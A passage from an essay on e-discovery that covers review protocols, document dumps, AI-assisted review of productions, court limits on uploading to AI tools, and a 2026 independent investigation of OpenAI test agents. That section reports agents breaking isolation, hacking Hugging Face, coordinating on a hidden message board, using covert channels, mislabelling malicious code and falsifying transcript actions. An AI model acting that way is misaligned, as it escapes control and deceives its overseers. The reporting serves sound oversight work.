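Rare words in real text cause a further problem. If a rejected email contains a word found nowhere else in the collection, a classifier can move that email alone across the boundary by giving the word a large enough weight, which makes the email a critical point. Unusual names and misspellings are common, so a classifier with a feature for every word might make most of the rejected documents critical. The minimum that the procedure must reveal for its guarantee could then be nearly everything.

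### Allowing for mistakes

*Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) builds a later version into continuous active learning. This version can handle cases where no boundary perfectly separates responsive from non-responsive documents. In each round, the third party orders the 1,000 top-ranked unread documents by score, and the producing party labels them. The software finds the cut-off that best fits these labels. The requesting party receives every document that is above the cut-off or labelled responsive.

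The third party then works down through the remaining rejected documents and shows some of them to the requesting party at random. Those just below the cut-off are the most likely to be shown. The chance for the document in position i is c/i, or certainty if c/i is more than 1, where

c = (2 + 2e/k) × ln(1/δ)

Here e is the number of documents on the wrong side of the cut-off according to the producing party's labels, k is the number of extra errors the parties will tolerate, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. If the court agrees with the requesting party that a document the producing party rejected is responsive, the third party opens the whole batch.

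Suppose about 980 of the 1,000 documents are below the cut-off, and k = 1 and δ = 1%, as in the paper's experiments. If the cut-off divided the batch perfectly, c would be 9.2, and the requesting party would see the first nine rejected documents for certain and about 52 altogether. If the cut-off got ten documents wrong, c would rise to 101, and the requesting party would see about 330. A document is easier to hide in a batch with more errors, so the third party has to show more of the batch.

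The paper also describes a more lenient version, in which the producing party reports only a cut-off and labels the documents above it. The third party opens the batch only if, at some point as it goes through the documents below the cut-off, it has found more responsive documents than nonresponsive ones, so a few responsive documents there are not enough.

Dong and colleagues tested both versions on two of the requests from Cormack and Grossman's 2014 comparison, with 30 rounds of review. They compared both versions with a simple safeguard that shows the requesting party every document reviewed. The stricter version reached the same recall as this safeguard and revealed up to 50% fewer irrelevant documents. The lenient version revealed less than a third as many irrelevant documents as the safeguard, but its recall was up to 10% lower.

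This can still be a lot of irrelevant documents. For one of the two requests, the lenient version revealed about a fifth of the irrelevant documents reviewed, or more than 5,000 after 30 rounds. In an ordinary CAL review the requesting party would see none, because lawyers remove them before production. Dong and colleagues doubt that anyone can reduce the number much. Even the original procedure revealed about 7% of irrelevant documents in artificial data where a straight boundary perfectly separated relevant documents from irrelevant ones. They used artificial data for that comparison because the real documents had too many features for the original procedure to handle.

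The simulated producing party always reported honestly, so the experiments measured the protocol's burden on an honest party, and only the mathematical results cover cheating. For a single batch with 100 responsive documents, where the best possible cut-off misclassifies ten documents, the stricter version guarantees at least 90% recall with 99% confidence, whatever the producing party reports. The lenient version guarantees 70%. Dong and colleagues have no such guarantee for a full review over many rounds.

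The protocol is weakest for a responsive document that the software ranks low. If the document is 900 places below the cut-off and the producing party calls it irrelevant, the batch may still look perfectly divided. The requesting party then has a 9.2 in 900 chance, or about 1%, of seeing it. A damaging email in vague or unusual language could easily rank that low.

The prediction that a self-interested party would report mostly honestly also depends on how the party values its documents. Dong and colleagues assume that hiding any responsive document is worth revealing the same number of irrelevant ones, and that the party would lose more than it could gain by opening a batch. These assumptions seem fair for routine documents, but a company that could lose a billion-dollar case over one email might risk showing its opponent a thousand irrelevant documents to hide it.

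Neither paper reports that anyone has used its protocol in a lawsuit. Both sides would have to trust a third party with all the files, and a judge would have to be available to settle disputed labels after each round. Sampling the null set doesn't require a trusted third party or a judge to settle labels after each round.

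## Using machine review on documents received

Once a production arrives, the requesting party may have far more documents than its lawyers can read, and most of them may be useless.

Lawyers call it flooding, or a "document dump", when a party sends so much irrelevant material that its opponent struggles to find the documents that matter. It is often hard to tell whether the party did this deliberately. In *Domestic Airline Travel*, for example, the judge attributed 2.9 million irrelevant documents to a glitch.

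### Youngevity v. Smith

Youngevity sells supplements, cosmetics and coffee through independent distributors. In 2016 it sued a competitor, Wakaya, alleging that former Youngevity distributors had set up Wakaya to compete with it unlawfully. Wakaya countersued. In May 2017 the two sides agreed on terms for searching their files and agreed to exchange hit lists, which show how many documents each term matched. Wakaya sent its list in June, but Youngevity had still not sent one by December, according to *Youngevity International Corp. v. Smith* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2017).

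Instead, Youngevity delivered 1.9 million pages in July and, by Wakaya's account, another 2.3 million in August. The pages included parcel-tracking notices, emails from the ticket seller StubHub and reminders to clean the office refrigerator. Wakaya reported that Youngevity admitted in September that it had not reviewed the documents before delivering them. Youngevity warned that they might include privileged material, and marked every page as restricted to Wakaya's lawyers. Soon after discovery closed, it said that a vendor's technical error had left out another 700,000 documents.

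If the documents averaged a little over four pages, as Youngevity's later ones did, there were nearly a million of them. Reading them at 25 an hour would take about 39,000 hours. Only lawyers were allowed to read the documents, which made this worse. Wakaya's own people, if they had once worked as Youngevity distributors, would have been the most likely to recognise a name or notice that something was missing.

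Magistrate Judge Jill Burkhardt suggested TAR, but the two sides could not agree on who should pay for it. In December 2017 she gave Youngevity a choice. It could redo the production by 16 February, this time with agreed search terms and a review for responsiveness and privilege, or it could hand over the missing 700,000 documents unreviewed and pay the reasonable cost of Wakaya running TAR on everything. She also made Youngevity pay the expenses caused by its blanket confidentiality marking. According to the software company CloudNine, she did not find that Youngevity had violated Rule 26(g).

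The second option looks like a good remedy for flooding because the party that skipped the review pays for it and the recipient decides what is relevant.

Youngevity chose to redo its production. Its new search terms matched about 1.25 million documents, and it used TAR to sort most of them. Burkhardt (2019) recounts in *Youngevity International, Corp. v. Smith et al* that Youngevity sent about 275,000 documents on the day of the deadline, with 72% fewer pages than the first production. Youngevity expected Wakaya to delete the first production, but Wakaya ran its own TAR on it and reported 23,565 responsive documents that the second production had left out.

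A requesting party can rarely make this comparison, because it normally doesn't see the null set, the documents that the other side's review rejected. Youngevity had accidentally given Wakaya a large part of the null set by sending everything the first time.

The 23,565 figure is based on Wakaya's own reading of the requests. Wakaya also considered about 200,000 of the 275,000 documents irrelevant, and asked the court to end the case in its favour. In April 2019 Burkhardt recommended that the district judge impose no sanctions. She noted that TAR can overlook an email that lacks context. Wakaya had also attached several of the "missing" documents to its own court filings, with Youngevity's page numbers on them, so Youngevity had evidently produced them and had not tried to hide them. And Wakaya had asked for sanctions without first raising its complaints with Youngevity.

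This is a fair answer to the accusation of hiding documents. But Burkhardt did not determine how many of the 23,565 were actually responsive, so nobody knows how good the second review was.

### Soto v. Bushmaster

eDiscovery Today's *Plaintiffs Claim Production by Remington Includes Thousands of Random Cartoons and More* (2021) quotes a motion by the Sandy Hook families in *Soto v. Bushmaster*, their suit against Remington. According to the motion, Remington had produced 46,061 documents over most of seven years. Of these, 18,465 were cartoons, 15,825 were leisure pictures, and 1,657 were videos and animations, which together made up 78% of the production. The families thought 6,606 of the documents might be useful.

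Many of the images came without complete metadata, the recorded details of a file such as its date and source. For about 17,000 files, the custodian was listed only as "Remington". The suit was about marketing, and a marketing department might have a business reason to keep an odd picture. Without complete metadata, the families could not tell whether a cartoon came from an advertising campaign or from someone's collection of jokes.

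They also found only 2,194 emails for the years 2006 to 2012 after removing duplicates, or about 26 a month. Remington employed more than 30 people in marketing in 2010 alone, which works out to less than one email a month for each of them. The families' lawyer told Time that what Remington had not handed over was more important than the cartoons.

These claims come from one side's motion, on which no judge had yet ruled. Remington's lawyer promised to answer what he believed were incorrect statements, half-truths and omissions. The families settled with Remington's insurers in 2022, before trial.

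A year before the cartoon motion, Judge Barbara Bellis of the Connecticut Superior Court ruled that the families could investigate whether Remington had met its obligations. She called this "fair game", according to *Judge Deals Remington A Setback In Sandy Hook Case* (2020), an article on Bearing Arms, a gun-rights site that disapproved of the ruling. Her approach favors requesting parties much more than the one in *Schulte*, where the court held that a suspicious number did not by itself justify an audit.

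### Reading a production from the top

The requesting party can use the same kinds of software as its opponent. It first loads the files with their metadata and removes exact duplicates. It also groups emails by conversation, so a reader can open the last message and see the earlier ones quoted below it.

The lawyers then rank the documents separately for each issue, so that documents on a large issue do not push those on a small one down the list. In a dispute about overheating batteries, one ranking might cover what the engineers knew and another what the company told its customers. To produce a ranking, the lawyers can train a classifier on examples they already have, such as their client's own letters, or write instructions for a language model.

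The requesting party's reviewers read each ranking from the top and retrain the classifier as they go. They can stop when further documents only repeat what they know, or when they have what they need to question a witness. This rule is sensible for a requesting party because it bears the consequences of its own mistakes.

Next the lawyers sample the documents they have not read. Suppose a production of 500,000 documents shrinks to 350,000 after duplicates are removed, and the lawyers read 8,000 of those. They then draw 1,500 at random from the remaining 342,000 and find six that matter. This suggests that about 1,400 important documents are still unread, although the true number could easily be from 500 to 3,000. The six are also useful as examples. If most of them are chat messages, the lawyers probably need to rank chat messages separately.

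No opponent draws this sample or labels it, and the requesting party has no reason to flatter its own result.

Software handles a flood of obvious junk quite well. Any sensible ranking puts refrigerator reminders at the bottom, and a lawyer can set aside thousands of cartoons by file type. But the junk also dilutes the sample. With another three million irrelevant documents in the unread pile, a random sample of 1,500 would have about a 54% chance of containing none of the 1,400 important ones. The lawyers should therefore set aside the kinds of file they are sure are irrelevant and sample the rest more heavily.

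### Looking for what is missing

Even a perfect ranking covers only the documents received, so it omits any email that the producing party withheld. Other documents in the production may still reply to that email, forward it or mention it.

| Gap | How to look for it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Count each person's messages by week or month | Leave, or routine deletion of old mail |
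| Custodians | List people who send or receive many messages but have no files of their own | The producing party removed their copies as duplicates |
| Replies and attachments | Match every reply to the message it answers, and every mention of an attachment to a file | The earlier message was privileged |
| Outside copies | Compare the production with emails from third parties or the client | The recipient was not one of the agreed custodians |

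Software can do much of this without judging what any document means. An email normally carries an identifying code, and a reply records the code of the message it answers. A program can therefore list every message that is missing from the production even though a reply to it was produced. The lawyers can compare this list with the other side's privilege log and ask about any messages the log doesn't account for.

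If a review misses a quarter of the responsive emails at random, and two later replies quote one of the missing emails, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of the replies arrived. But the list will not include a conversation if the review missed every email in it.

Counts and outside copies are more promising for detecting a missing subject. The count of 26 emails a month in *Soto* makes a complete production hard to believe unless Remington had deleted a great deal, though it doesn't identify any particular missing email. Outside copies can give a rough estimate of recall without the producing party's help. If a supplier hands over 200 relevant emails exchanged with the company, and 130 of them also appear in the company's production, recall for emails of this kind is about 65%, with a 95% range of roughly 58% to 72%. Recall for internal emails could well be lower, since the company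 knows that its supplier kept copies of the emails they exchanged and has more reason to be careful about producing them.

A gap in a production does not prove that anyone hid documents. In *Youngevity*, Wakaya pointed to testimony that certain emails sending out the complaint existed, although they were missing from the second production. Burkhardt replied that there could be many reasons for an omission. A gap is still a good reason to ask a question, and under a rule like the one in *Schulte*, pointing to a gap may be the only way to get an answer.

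### Asking a language model

A language model can do much of the reading. It can summarise a long report, draft questions for a witness, or build a chronology by extracting the date, event and people from each document. It can also answer questions about the documents. The software usually finds the passages most closely related to the question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer that cites them.

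Searching with a model helps a party that does not know its opponent's vocabulary, because a question about overheating may bring up an email about a burning smell. A model can also help find gaps in the production. It can list remarks such as "as I said in Tuesday's memo", which a program that matches identifying codes would miss, so that somebody can check whether the memo was received.

Models make mistakes, however, and the lawyer has to open the cited document to catch them. Suppose the model gives 14 March as the date an engineer first reported overheating. The lawyer opens the cited email and sees that 14 March is the date of a reply, and that the original report, quoted below it, is dated 2 March. By reading one email, she has corrected a mistake that could have embarrassed her at a deposition.

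But opening the citations only checks what the model included. If the search missed an even earlier email, no citation will lead her to it. An answer that no email mentions smoke is even harder to check, because it has no citations to open. A summary, like a production, can therefore have high precision and low recall.

She can test for omissions by sampling. If she finds 20 significant events in a random selection of documents and the chronology contains 17 of them, it is missing about 15%. With so few events, the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 38%, but even this rough check might show that she should not rely on the chronology yet.

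The documents can also contain text that tries to influence the model reading them.

### Limits on uploading documents

A party can use machine review on documents it receives only if it is allowed to give them to a model. Parties usually exchange sensitive files under a protective order, a court order that limits who may see them and for what purpose. According to *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* (Bush, 2026), at least five federal district courts issued or analysed clauses in such orders that restrict generative AI between 2025 and early 2026.

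Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer, was suing his former employer, V2X, for discrimination. Both sides appeared to be using AI. V2X wanted to know which tool Morgan used and to restrict what he could put into it. Morgan objected that this would deprive him of modern tools while V2X's law firm kept using its own proprietary AI.

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (30 March 2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell accepted that work-product protection can cover a litigant's use of AI even if he has no lawyer. But Morgan had not shown how the name of a tool would reveal his strategy, so he had to disclose any tool he had used on confidential documents.

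She also wrote a clause for both sides that bars anyone from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids the provider from storing or using the material to train or improve its model. The contract must also forbid the provider from passing the material on, unless the service requires it, and must let the user delete all of it. The user must keep written proof of these terms.

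Dominguez Braswell expected the clause to rule out most, and perhaps all, free or low-cost mainstream tools, and acknowledged that this puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. Accounts with the necessary terms may be available only to organisations, or too expensive for someone in Morgan's position. He could still use AI without uploading confidential information. She also warned both sides not to mark too many documents as confidential.

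That warning is important because, under her clause, the marking determines which documents a party may review with a cheap tool. A party that marked 4.2 million pages as confidential without looking at them, as Youngevity did, would keep both its opponent's colleagues and its opponent's software away from them.

Five days earlier, Angel Mitchell, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas, had gone further. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, people living within three miles of a chemical plant in Kansas City were suing its past and present owners over emissions. The protective order already kept confidential documents out of "open" AI tools, meaning public ones that may learn from what users submit. Mitchell extended that restriction to everything produced in discovery. Both sides may still use secure "closed" tools.

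The residents may still post a non-confidential document on a website but may not give it to a public chatbot. Mitchell's reasons for the distinction were that a public tool could gather such material on a far larger scale, and that it would be practically impossible to get a privileged document back once a model had been trained on it. She was also concerned about privacy law and the security of the chemical industry. Finally, she argued that companies might produce less or redact more if they expected their files to end up in a public tool, which would leave requesting parties with less information.

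The residents argued that the rule would raise their costs. Mitchell rejected this because they had not tried to estimate the increase, and she observed that class actions are expensive anyway. She also accepted that the rule put the same financial burden on both sides. The price of a tool is the same for both, but it is a much larger share of a small budget, and a large law firm may already have paid it. Price quotations would probably strengthen this argument in future cases.

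Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) emphasises that neither decision prohibits AI in litigation, which is more reassuring for a law firm than for Morgan. A litigant with little money can still use ordinary software, without a language model, to remove duplicates, count messages by month and look for missing replies. A model that runs entirely on the litigant's own computer might also satisfy the orders, because it sends nothing to a provider, but neither judge discussed this.

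### A record made by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. Outsiders who wanted to know what had happened faced a very large record held by the company under investigation.

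In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research explain how they read the material. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits.

OpenAI controlled the investigators' access. It set the dates that the investigation covered and agreed on the questions with them. The investigators could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for more, and OpenAI supplied it several times. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators stated that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth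 of free access to OpenAI's models.

Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A requesting party in a lawsuit does not need an invitation, because a court can order its opponent to hand over documents.

The messages came from a copy of one storage area with about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million of them began with the two letters the agents used to mark a message, and the investigators worked from these. They and an OpenAI researcher examined the other entries to check that none contained deliberate communication.

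The investigators also needed the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a selection favours agents that joined the attack, so it is a poor guide to what all the agents on the board were doing. After the investigators raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI searched more broadly for any transcript that mentioned the board's address. This returned 1,196 transcripts, and the two sets together came to about 1,300.

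To test whether any transcripts were missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is the outside-copies test from litigation, which uses one record to check another. If they had found a transcript for all 100 messages, they could have said with 95% confidence that less than about 3% of the board's messages came from agents missing from their set.

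The test has the same weakness, because it can only reveal agents that posted on the board. The agents had other channels, including some outside OpenAI's systems, and an agent that used only those would have left no message to trace. Based on their scans of the transcripts, the investigators thought these channels carried a small minority of the traffic. Most transcripts were also missing small parts, and about 7% contained actions that the agents had deliberately falsified, though only in small experiments.

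Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had agents running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and picked out passages for people to inspect. The investigators checked what they could, but they often had to rely on the agents' account because individual messages made little sense out of context.

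They caught several mistakes, some of them late. One reading agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. For example, when one agent gave a malicious software change a harmless-looking label, the model did not plainly describe that agent as deceptive. Similarly, if a company described a serious fault as a minor adjustment in its emails, a model reading them might repeat that description.

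GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. They saw no sign of this but doubted they would have noticed. They thought a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read that much in the time available.

### Two debaters with the same evidence

Researchers have also proposed using one AI system to find errors in another's claims. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei described a contest in which two systems defend different answers to a question and a human judge decides which system was more truthful. The judge does not have to check everything, because each system has a reason to point out the other's errors.

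"AI safety via debate" reports a test of debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed, revealing six of its pixels one at a time to a third program that acted as judge. The judge chose correctly 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six pixels picked at random.

Both debaters could see the whole image, so an honest debater could respond to a misleading pixel by showing a better one. But shared evidence does not guarantee that the honest debater will win. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020, a debater makes a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, but cannot show the judge which step is wrong.

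A party that receives too many documents to read is in a somewhat similar position, since it holds the decisive document but may be unable to find it. The comparison with debate fails when that document is missing from the production, because the requesting party is then like a debater who sees only the pixels its opponent has chosen to reveal. It can argue that the documents it received do not fit together, as the Sandy Hook families did with their 26 emails a month, but it cannot show the judge the missing one. Letting it label a random sample of the null set would give it a few documents that its opponent did not choose.
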